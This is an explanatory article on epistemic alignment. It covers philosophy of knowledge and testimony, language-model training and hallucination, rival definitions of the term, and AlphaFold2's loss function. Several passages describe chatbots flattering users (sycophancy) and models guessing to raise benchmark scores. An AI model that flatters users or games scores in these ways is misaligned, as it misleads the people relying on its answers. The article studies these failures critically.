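# Epistemic alignment: whether AI systems can share human standards of knowledge and justification

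## Knowledge, justification and how AI systems arrive at answers

Epistemic alignment is the fit between an AI system's aims, methods or answers and the standards by which people judge knowledge. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. Philosophers of science ask about this fit when researchers use machine learning, software that picks up patterns from data, to make discoveries, and machine-learning researchers ask about it for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Epistemic alignment appears to differ from value alignment, the fit between an AI system's aims and what people want or morally ought to want.

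Suppose a woman who has felt tired for months types her blood results into a chatbot. They show low haemoglobin, unusually small red cells and low ferritin (a protein that stores iron). The chatbot correctly answers that she is short of iron. Does the chatbot know this, and does she know it once she believes the answer?

Studies have often found language models as accurate as physicians at diagnosis, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, and the models can also explain in plain language why a diagnosis seems likely. But a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, which compares models' reasoning with rationales that experts wrote, describes such a case. Suppose the woman's chatbot misread the ferritin result and still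 concluded that she had iron deficiency.

### What knowing requires

Philosophers usually start from the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows a claim if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Analysis of Knowledge*).

Truth here depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can find out. The woman's iron was low before anyone drew her blood. If someone flips a coin and loses it down a drain before seeing how it landed, there is still a fact about which side came up.

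Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure of a claim than to thinking it probable. It is harder to say what would count as belief in a machine. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model believes a claim if it gives that claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. One strict definition of knowledge in the paper also requires the model to believe whatever follows from the claim, and nothing that contradicts it. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. It therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals on the strict definition. But when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave a sound one that accounted for the animal's unusual traits, so it did know on a definition that requires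 only a true belief with a justification. A biology student who made the same mistake about eggs would probably still be credited with knowing that platypuses are mammals, which is some reason to think the strict definition is too strict.

Justification separates knowledge from a lucky guess. If William feels certain, for no particular reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, William had a true belief but didn't know how the coin would land. Having good evidence isn't enough either, because the belief must also be based on that evidence. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but is then convinced of the danger by a black cat crossing the street. The chatbot that misread the ferritin seems much like Ingrid, since the blood results support its answer but the answer isn't based on them.

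Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on what is in the believer's mind and, on a common version of the view, only on what the believer can reach by reflection. The woman would be justified if she could look over her reasons and see that they support the diagnosis.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say anything about that process. Alvin Goldman gave the view its best-known form in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he supported it by pointing out that wishful thinking and confused reasoning, which nobody accepts as good grounds for belief, often lead to falsehoods.

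Philosophers still dispute which view is right, but both face a puzzle from a three-page paper. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagined that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, yet he surely doesn't know it, since it is true because of coins he never counted. Philosophers now call these Gettier cases, and few still think that justified true belief is enough for knowledge.

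The woman may be in Smith's position. Suppose she has used the chatbot for years, has checked its answers against her doctor's, and has nearly always found them right. Then she has good reason to believe its diagnosis, which is true. If the chatbot misread her ferritin and reached the right diagnosis by accident, her belief is justified but true only by luck.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the machine itself, likening correct actions that come with incorrect explanations to Gettier cases. This comparison is looser because the explanation a model prints may have little to do with the computation that produced its answer. In that case, a bad explanation doesn't show that the answer was lucky, since the computation could still be reliable.

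People also use "know" more loosely. When asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, people naturally count everyone who wrote "Vienna", without asking about their reasons. Much research on language models has used the word in roughly this way, crediting a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". This may explain some of the disagreement over whether models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. The two groups also differed on what knowledge is, with 52% of the computer scientists agreeing that true belief is enough for knowledge and 49%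 of the philosophers disagreeing. The survey is small and predates today's models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Understanding something goes further than knowing it, because it means grasping why it is so and what would change if conditions were different. The woman could know that she is short of iron without knowing what that has to do with small red cells. If she understood it, she could explain that the body needs iron to make haemoglobin, and that if her ferritin had been normal, her doctor might have looked for another cause, such as the inherited condition thalassaemia.

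### Taking a machine's word for it

The woman accepted the diagnosis on the word of someone, or something, else rather than working it out herself. Philosophers call learning this way testimony, a term that covers a friend's remark or a textbook as well as evidence in court. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful. As Gelfert notes in *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it works.

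The main dispute about testimony is over what a hearer needs in order to be justified in believing a speaker. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are clearly justified in believing it. If a stranger tells you the same thing, it is less clear that you are. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes two positions on such cases. Reductionists say that you need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say that you may believe what people tell you unless you have reason to doubt it. Critics of reductionism point to three-year-olds, who learn from their parents without having checked their parents' record, and to the traveller who asks a passer-by for directions to the hotel. Critics of non-reductionism point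 to the anonymous blogger, whom it seems foolish to believe just because you have no reason not to.

The woman's reliance on the chatbot is hard to justify on either position. A reductionist will want to know how she checked the chatbot, and for medical answers the only check most people have is a doctor, whose word is more testimony. Non-reductionism seems more favourable to her, but one defence of it, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that human beings have a natural disposition to tell the truth and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Whether or not this is true of people, it does not carry over to a chatbot, whose dispositions come from its training.

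### How a model comes by its answers

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. To train one, engineers need examples (the training data) and a formula that scores the model's errors on them (the loss function). A computer runs some examples through the model, calculates the loss, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. For a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the loss might measure how far the model's predicted probability of pneumonia was from a radiologist's label for each image.

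Language models go through two broad stages of this. In pretraining the data are an enormous body of text, and the task is usually to predict each word from the words before it. (Strictly, the units are fragments of words.) The usual loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

where N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum. A word to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. By making the total as small as possible, training brings the model's predictions close to the patterns of the text.

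Imitating mostly true text gets a model a long way towards saying true things, but it can't get the model all the way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on the errors of pretrained models that holds even if every training example is correct. Their argument turns generating statements into sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random. Then use the model's own probabilities to sort the pile, accepting a statement if the model rates it likelier than a fixed threshold. They show that

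error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, that is, from matching real frequencies. Both corrections are often small, so a model that sorts badly must also generate a good many errors.

The sorting fails for birthdays because no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and the 364 wrong dates sound as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

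In the second stage, post-training, developers turn a model that imitates text into one that answers questions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict these choices, and then they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. In another method, developers reward the model when its answer passes a check run by a program, such as matching the known result of a mathematics problem or, for code, passing a set of tests.

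This procedure does not directly assess justification. The pretraining loss depends on how well the model predicts text. A program that marks a multiple-choice medical exam compares a letter with the answer key, so a model that reaches the correct diagnosis of iron deficiency by misreading the ferritin result gets the same score as one that reads it correctly. Training can still favor justified answers indirectly. A human rater may prefer an answer with good reasons, developers can reward individual reasoning steps as well as the result, and sound methods tend to earn more reward over many problems because they tend to reach right answers. A reliabilist might be content with that last route. In every case, though, training acts on a score, and someone still has to check whether high-scoring answers are well supported.

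### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A score of this kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Proxies tend to stop being good measures once people aim at them. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of the tests developers use to compare language models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models might each be able to answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 30, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guessed, because it scores 76 rather than 70, even though it also gave 24 false answers.

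Human preference is a proxy too. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preferences. Optimising against it can then favour plausible-sounding answers over true ones, a risk that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also notes. However, Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on preferences reduced falsehoods, including common misconceptions, so it doesn't necessarily make models less truthful overall.

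### How much people now rest on the answers

These questions had little practical importance when few people believed things because a machine had said so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), Beisbart observes that many people are now used to consulting chatbots, and asks whether they are justified in basing beliefs on the answers. Justification is easiest to defend in Beisbart's example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data show that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate, so a biologist seems justified in believing the next one. People who ask a chatbot about their own health seldom have a comparable record of its accuracy to rely on.

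*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health or medical reason. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the person most likely to catch a wrong answer. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful, though people can find an answer helpful without being able to tell whether it is right.

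## What researchers have meant by epistemic alignment

Researchers have used "epistemic alignment" for several different problems, so the same chatbot can be aligned under one definition but not another. The definitions differ on what has to be aligned (a system's objective, its answers, the process behind them, or what people know about the system), whose standards apply, and what counts as failure.

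### What people know about a government's system

An early definition concerned the public sector. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, set out to give public administration and computer science a common vocabulary. They extracted 69 concepts from 99 influential articles and mapped which concepts tended to occur together. One cluster, which they labelled "epistemic validation concerns", included transparency, trust, confidence and accountability.

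They then proposed three dimensions for judging a government's AI system. Operational fitness is roughly how well it works, and normative divergence is how far its behaviour departs from what institutions and affected people accept. Epistemic alignment, called "epistemic completeness" in parts of the text, is how well information about the system's composition and functions meets codified standards of knowledge sharing. It is meant to provide evidence on whether claims that the system works are warranted.

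Suppose a benefits office uses a model to select claims for a fraud check. The system does well on this definition if the office publishes what data the model uses, how it selects claims and how often those claims turn out to be fraudulent. A more accurate model would do badly if the office kept this information secret.

Straub and colleagues distinguish three levels of epistemic alignment. At the nominal level, information about the system meets basic benchmarks, especially for transparency, but knowledge of it is incomplete. At the dispersed level, the information exceeds those benchmarks, but some affected parties know much more than others. At the uniform level, it meets every standard, including those for reproducibility and openness. In one passage, this level means that everyone has complete and equal knowledge of the system, and in another, that each party has the knowledge appropriate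 to its dealings with the system. The second description seems more sensible, because a claimant needs to know why the model flagged the claim and how to appeal, but has little use for the engineers' test logs.

For example, they place complex autonomous weapons at the nominal level and the software that suggests related pages on the UK government's website at the dispersed level. They based these placements on surveys of public attitudes where they could and otherwise on their own interpretation, so the placements are only illustrative.

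This definition lets an outsider check a system against a written standard, such as the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Standard. But the standard may require too little. If it required the benefits office only to name its supplier, the office could comply fully without telling the claimant anything useful. The definition also doesn't directly address the question from the previous section, whether a person is justified in believing a particular answer.

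### Matching a user's profile

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, applied the phrase to conversations with chatbots. They found that the products they examined offered no structured way to ask a chatbot to cite reputable sources, say how sure it is or include several perspectives. People who want these things therefore copy prompts from each other without measuring whether the prompts work.

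Under their definition, a user has a profile with three parts. The first, r, is how much risk of a false answer the user will accept to avoid getting no answer. The second, p, is the user's ranking of ways to present the information. The third, t, covers aids, such as citations, that help the user decide how far to rely on an answer. The system also has a profile, and epistemic alignment fails when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold.

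The woman who asked a chatbot about her blood results might have a low r, because a wrong diagnosis could lead her to skip the doctor. Someone looking for ideas for a novel might have a high one. A chatbot that treats them identically will be misaligned with at least one of them, even if it is equally accurate for both. The definition's main strength seems to be that it accounts for how reasonable people can want different trade-offs between a wrong answer and no answer. A developer can't work out which trade-off a given user wants from the chatbot's average accuracy.

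Clark and colleagues also set out ten challenges, drawn from the philosophical literature on knowledge. Four concern what a model will say. It should decline to answer at an appropriate rate, avoid excessive neutrality, include a range of viewpoints, and address a user's mistaken assumptions instead of agreeing to please them (sycophancy). Three concern the question. The model should clarify ambiguous requests, take account of who is asking, and adapt to the cultural or professional setting. It should also use tools such as web search when they would help, and attribute its sources accurately. The last challenge is that users shouldn't need to be good at writing prompts to get any of this.

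#### How far apart is too far?

A definition of this form can't be applied until someone decides how to measure the distance. Suppose each part of the profile runs from 0 to 1. The woman's r is 0.2 and the chatbot behaves as if it were 0.7, a gap of 0.5. She ranks good evidence first, plain language second and brevity third, but the chatbot puts brevity ahead of plain language. That reverses one of the three possible pairs, a gap of 1/3. She wants citations, a statement of confidence and advice on when to see a doctor, and the chatbot supplies two of the three, another gap of 1/3.

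With equal weights the distance is

(0.5 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.39

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 it is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.43

If the threshold is 0.4, the chatbot is aligned with her on the first calculation and misaligned on the second, although neither she nor the chatbot has changed. Someone might also reasonably use only the largest gap, which is 0.5, instead of an average.

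The idea of a profile doesn't settle which of these is right. Unless the measure is fixed in advance, two auditors could apply the definition faithfully and disagree, and a company could pick the weights under which its product passes. Choosing weights also means judging which standards matter most. For a medical question, it is hard to see why a taste for brevity should count as much as the risk of a false diagnosis. Users could set their own weights, but the research began from the observation that they already struggle to express simpler preferences. Reporting the three gaps separately would avoid much of the trouble.

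#### The user who wants to be flattered

A harder case is a user whose standards are bad. A man convinced that vitamin drips cured his fatigue might ask a chatbot only for sources that agree with him. If the chatbot complies, it matches his profile perfectly, because the distance between what he asked for and what he received is zero.

One defence of the framework is that minimising sycophancy is among its ten challenges. Clark and colleagues describe this challenge as managing a user's incorrect assumptions, and a chatbot that reinforces this man's assumption has clearly not done that. But his own profile can't be used to show that his assumption is incorrect, so the definition then needs a standard from outside the user. If the challenge only applies when a user wants to hear disagreement, it doesn't help in his case.

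Many users don't want a chatbot to flatter them. One instruction that the researchers collected tells the chatbot not to affirm the user's messages without justification, and another asks for opinions that needn't match the user's own. A chatbot serves these users by resisting flattery. But the case of the man with the vitamin drips shows that a response can fit a user's preferences without meeting good standards of evidence.

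### What users ask for and what companies offered

The evidence for the ten challenges comes from Reddit. Clark and colleagues searched two years of posts about customising ChatGPT and Claude, and used a small language model to find comments that contained a real custom instruction, meaning a standing request that a user gives a chatbot. They found 128 examples. A larger model, GPT-4o, labelled the challenges each one addressed, and two human experts checked the labels, with an agreement score of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). About 92% of the instructions addressed at least one challenge, 80% addressed several, and each of the ten challenges appeared at least once.

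The researchers seem too generous in regarding this as strong validation of the framework. They gave GPT-4o the list of ten challenges and asked it to find matching passages, which can show that users care about the items on the list but not that the list is complete. Some of the labels are also broad enough to fit many instructions, and people who post their prompts on Reddit are probably keener and more demanding than most users.

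The instructions are more persuasive than the percentages. One user asks the chatbot to say "I don't know" when a question goes beyond its knowledge, and another tells it to "Avoid Morality Advice and Qualifiers". No single default level of caution would suit both. This is fairly good evidence that users differ in something like r, even if one doubts the distance measure.

The instructions also reveal what users believe about how chatbots work. The most common belief is that a chatbot has bad default habits that the user must suppress, so people tell it to skip disclaimers and apologies. Others assign it the role of a leading expert, hoping this will solve several problems at once. A third group treats it as a machine with adjustable settings. One user typed "temperature: 0.2" into an instruction for coding tasks. Temperature is a real setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words,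 but developers set it outside the conversation. Typing it into a prompt does not change it, though the user would have had no easy way to find this out.

Clark and colleagues then examined what OpenAI and Anthropic said about their products. Two annotators read model cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), release notes, recent blog posts and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They found explicit references to all ten challenges in the Model Spec, including a warning against saying yes to everything. But they also found that it mentions reliable sources without giving a detailed way to verify citations, and includes little about questions whose answers depend on the cultural setting. Anthropic's documents covered sycophancy, refusals and invented citations but included less about hedging and the range of viewpoints.

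Part of that difference may come from the documents' different purposes. The Model Spec is meant to describe intended behaviour, while the main Anthropic document in the comparison, the model card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly reports tests. A company can have a policy on hedging without including it in a model card.

The findings about features are less open to this objection. Both companies let users write custom instructions and group their files into projects, and Anthropic also offered a choice of styles. Neither had a specific control for citation standards, how to express uncertainty or the balance of perspectives, and neither gave users a way to check that the chatbot had followed a preference. The researchers propose adding such controls, along with visible notes on how a preference changed an answer, settings that adapt to a user's habits, and guidance on the trade-offs. The findings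 describe the products of early 2025, when the Model Spec in the audit was current, and may not match what the companies offer in late 2026.

### Evidence, process and objective

Other definitions use a standard that doesn't depend on the user. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) calls a model epistemically aligned when the force of its assertions matches its evidence. The paper opens with the example of a chatbot that tells a customer their package should arrive in three to five business days, without access to any shipping data. The customer may be delighted with such a definite answer, so the chatbot might meet a definition based only on the user's profile, but it doesn't meet DeVilling's.

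In DeVilling's hypothetical example, the failure is in the wording. A model has 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence is accurate. But if it states every answer as fact, its users can't tell that three in ten are wrong. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* addresses a related failure, in which people and machines express uncertainty in incompatible ways.

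DeVilling argues that training on human preferences is to blame because it rewards pleasing answers and gives truth no weight. That is too strong, since raters often know or can look up the right answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced falsehoods. One can still accept DeVilling's definition, that assertions should match evidence, and think that training on preferences sometimes helps.

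Much technical work pursues similar aims with little discussion of whose standards apply. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, identifies 17 papers that treat alignment as reliability in dialogue. A model should get its facts right, avoid contradicting itself between turns, and give answers that agree with its internal state. According to the review, these papers assume that users want these properties. The assumption is reasonable for most users, but the properties can conflict. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer early in a conversation, it can't correct the answer later without contradicting itself.

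All of these definitions judge a system by what it tells people. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the important difference between humans and AI is instead in how they arrive at their answers. It lists seven things that make human judgement possible and that language models lack, including experience, a grasp of causes and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). On this view, the gap remains even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without the work of judging it.

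If alignment requires a process like the human one, then no current language model is aligned, and giving better answers wouldn't make one aligned. That requirement seems too demanding. A pocket calculator doesn't do long division the way a schoolchild does, but nobody thinks it violates the standards of arithmetic. A reliabilist would care more about how often the model's process goes wrong than about whether it resembles ours. The paper's point is stronger for an internalist, who requires reasons that the believer can reflect on. It is also stronger in unfamiliar cases, where a past record of right answers is a poor guide and the process matters more.

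Other work looks at what a system was built to do. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, asks whether the objective given to a system used in research fits the aims that research pursues for their own sake, such as truth or understanding. Thais, Trotta and colleagues, in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, call for alignment with the goals and values of science as a whole. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) distinguishes the epistemic goals of individuals from those of societies, which may conflict.

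### Agreement without truth

In some research the phrase describes a relation between believers, and truth doesn't come into it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studies teams of software agents that search a grid for a target. Each agent has a set of probabilities for where the target is, and epistemic alignment is the similarity of these beliefs across the team. The measure is the average divergence between pairs of agents:

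A = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ D(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Here n is the number of agents, bᵢ is the set of probabilities that agent i holds, and the sum runs over every pair of agents. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents have identical beliefs and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when their beliefs don't overlap at all, so low divergence means high alignment.

If one agent is certain of the right square and another is certain of a wrong one, their divergence is 0.69, the worst possible. If both are certain of the same wrong square, it is 0, which is perfect alignment. *The Cost of Consensus* states this explicitly and measures accuracy separately, by how much probability the agents give to the target's true location.

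*Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) defines the alignment between a claim and a listener as the share of possibilities the listener hasn't ruled out that both fit the evidence and make the claim true. Suppose you think your keys are in one of four places, three of them in the kitchen. If someone tells you they are in the kitchen, and no evidence excludes any of the places, the alignment is 3/4. If the evidence excludes one of the kitchen places, the alignment falls to 2/4. The lower the alignment, the more friction the claim meets. This measure is useful for predicting which claims people will find easy to accept, but it would be a poor goal for a chatbot, because a claim that fits what someone already believes can easily be false.

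*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) does take competence into account. It defines "social-epistemic alignment" as the correlation between how much influence each agent in a group has and how competent the agent is. In three sets of results the correlation was +0.58, +0.04 and −0.51. Where it was negative, agents shifted towards adopting weaker information from influential sources. Two groups could have equally competent members but opposite correlations, so this alignment is a property of the group and can't be found by testing its members one at a time.

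The table compares the main definitions.

| Source | What is aligned | With what | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straub and colleagues | Information about a government's system | Codified standards of knowledge sharing | Affected people can't learn what they need to know |
| Clark and colleagues | How a chatbot delivers information | The user's profile | The distance exceeds a threshold |
| DeVilling | The force of an assertion | The evidence the system has | The answer sounds surer than the evidence allows |
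| *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* | The process behind an answer | Human judgement | Plausible language replaces evaluation |
| Boge | The objective given to a system | What the research seeks for its own sake | The objective serves something else |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Agents' beliefs | One another's beliefs | The agents disagree |

Whether the chatbot that misread the woman's ferritin and still diagnosed iron deficiency counts as epistemically aligned depends on the definition. Its reasoning doesn't matter under the government definition, only what its maker has disclosed about it. It may well meet the profile definition if it answered with the caution, style and citations she wanted. It fails the process definition, but so would a chatbot that had read the ferritin correctly. DeVilling's definition is harder to apply because the chatbot had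 evidence for a confident diagnosis but didn't base its answer on it. A definition in terms of evidence has to specify whether having the evidence is enough.

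## When a machine's objective departs from the aims of research

Scientists who train a model give it an objective, and the model can meet that objective without giving them what their research was for. Boge calls this the epistemic alignment problem, in a paper that the Philosophy of Science Association accepted for its 2026 meeting. The argument runs as follows:

1. A loss function specifies the objective that researchers give a machine-learning system.
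2. Research seeks some things for their own sake (final values) and prizes others because they help to reach those things (instrumental values).
3. The research context determines which final value comes first.
4. So the objective must be aligned with that final value.

### Where the premises come from

The idea that a formula fixes a machine's objective comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worried about systems that are very good at optimising a slightly wrong formula. Boge concentrates on the loss function because it makes a mismatch easy to see, but grants that biased data or an unsuitable design can also cause a mismatch. For example, COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, picked up racial biases from past court decisions.

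The premise about values starts from Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of the qualities by which he thought scientists judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope (how much they cover), simplicity and fruitfulness (how much new research they lead to). It isn't obvious why all of these should matter. One answer is that simple theories with wide scope are more likely to be true. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, is a problem for this answer. It is complex, does only one job and owes its success to being fitted to data, yet nobody regards those features as reasons to doubt its predictions.

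Heather Douglas proposed in 2009 that internal consistency and the ability to predict are the only requirements on all scientific work, and that simplicity, scope and fruitfulness are aids to thinking. Boge objects that this doesn't explain why scientists happily give up the aids to get accurate predictions sooner. The objection seems a little unfair, since we would expect people to give up aids first. Boge objects more convincingly that a theory that was merely consistent and good at predicting would not satisfy scientists, which means something must be missing from Douglas's list.

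Boge draws on a distinction from Duncan Pritchard, who calls an epistemic good fundamental if it is at least sometimes valuable as more than a means to another epistemic good. A doctor, for example, wants a ferritin test to be accurate in order to find out whether a patient is short of iron, so the test's accuracy is instrumental.

Philosophers disagree about what science seeks for its own sake, and the main candidates are truth, knowledge and understanding. It is hard to explain why knowledge is better than true belief alone, since directions that are right by luck still get you to your hotel. Understanding usually involves truth but can rest partly on falsehoods, as when a student learns why a pendulum swings from a model that ignores air resistance. Mathematicians face a similar question about whether a proof that nobody understands gives them what they seek.

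For Boge, the main aim depends on the kind of research. Scientists looking for a promising hypothesis can stop when they have one that is plausibly true, so their main aim is truth. Scientists exploring with experiments can stop when they have firmly established a new phenomenon, so their main aim is knowledge. In other research, a prediction is of little use without an explanation.

No loss function contains a term for knowledge or understanding, so calling one "aligned" presumably means that reducing the loss tends to produce knowledge or understanding. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

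Boge distinguishes two levels of misalignment. At level one, researchers deliberately set aside the final value that has priority in their context and give the system an objective that serves only an instrumental value. At level two, the objective doesn't fit the final value and the researchers don't realise it. Boge thinks only this second, inadvertent kind of misalignment should really worry us.

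### AlphaFold2 and the folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025) divide the "folding problem" into three questions: what balance of forces makes the folded shape stable, how the chain finds that shape so quickly, and whether anyone can predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

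The speed of protein folding is a puzzle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gives an estimate of 10⁴⁷ possible shapes for a chain of 100 amino acids. Trying them all, at one every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, would take 10³² seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁴ years. Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so folding can't be a random search.

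Researchers can answer the question about prediction with AlphaFold2. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that its median error for a protein's backbone in a blind contest in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The researchers claimed only to have addressed the "structure prediction component" of the folding problem.

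The main part of the loss function measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions. Training software lays the predicted structure over the real one so that they line up at one amino acid, measures the distance between the two positions of every atom, and repeats this for each amino acid. In outline,

loss = average over k and i of min(dₖᵢ, c)

where dₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i when the structures line up at amino acid k. The cap c stops a few very bad errors from dominating. Smaller terms reward the model for predicting distances between amino acids, filling in hidden parts of related proteins' sequences, and estimating its own accuracy.

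Boge concludes that nothing in the loss rewards information about mechanism. This needs a small qualification, because Jumper and colleagues built physical and geometric assumptions into the network and, late in training, penalised structures that violate the rules of chemical bonding. But those rules concern what a finished protein can look like, so the loss would be the same whether a model retraced the protein's real route to its shape or took an impossible one.

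Boge considers AlphaFold2 deliberately misaligned, because research on protein folding puts understanding first and the designers chose predictive accuracy instead. He gives three reasons not to be alarmed. First, AlphaFold2 has produced knowledge, which is worth having for its own sake even when understanding is the main aim. Second, prediction can count as a narrower research context, with which AlphaFold2 is well aligned. Third, AlphaFold2 may have learned something about the forces that drive folding anyway.

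### What AlphaFold2 learned about energy

The evidence for that last reason comes from *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022). A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy, so a program that could calculate the energy of any shape could in principle recognise the right one. AlphaFold2 usually relies instead on comparing the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together over evolution.

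Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld the evolutionary evidence and gave AlphaFold2 a single sequence and a "decoy", a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They then combined the model's confidence in its output with the similarity between the output and the decoy, and checked whether this score tracked the decoy's real quality. Across 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, the average rank correlation was 0.925, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The correlation for a hand-designed energy function from Rosetta, an older program, was 0.760.

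AlphaFold2 predicted these structures badly when given neither the evolutionary evidence nor a decoy. Roney and Ovchinnikov infer that it has learned an energy function for scoring candidate structures, but needs the evolutionary evidence to find the region to search. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the real structure, and they say it is not thermodynamic energy.

Balasco and colleagues gave AlphaFold the sequence of a well-studied protein with up to eight mutations, each of which could destroy the protein's structure in experiments. AlphaFold still predicted something close to the intact shape, though a model that had learned the forces involved should have done better.

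Proteins that switch between two shapes are another hard test. For *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 of these proteins. Versions of AlphaFold found both shapes for only 32, although both were probably in the training data for most or all of the proteins. For proteins outside the training data, they found the second shape in one case out of seven. When the two shapes differed in energy, AlphaFold2 favoured the lower-energy one half the time, no better than chance. The researchers attribute some successes to memorised structures. CFold, a related model, systematically failed when the second shape was missing from its training data, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026).

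In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that systems like AlphaFold2 probably represent important aspects of the world accurately, because their predictive success would otherwise be hard to explain. Memorization explains part of AlphaFold2's success with the fold-switching proteins, but it can't explain all of the model's success, since it also does well on proteins unlike any it was trained on.

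Mehta's *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) is more encouraging for Boge. Mehta gradually shrank and smoothed the numbers inside the model and observed how its predicted structures broke down. For ubiquitin, a small and stable protein, the contacts broke in the same order as in laboratory experiments, while random changes of the same size produced only broken chains. However, this was only one protein of three, and for KaiB, which switches folds, the missing shape never appeared.

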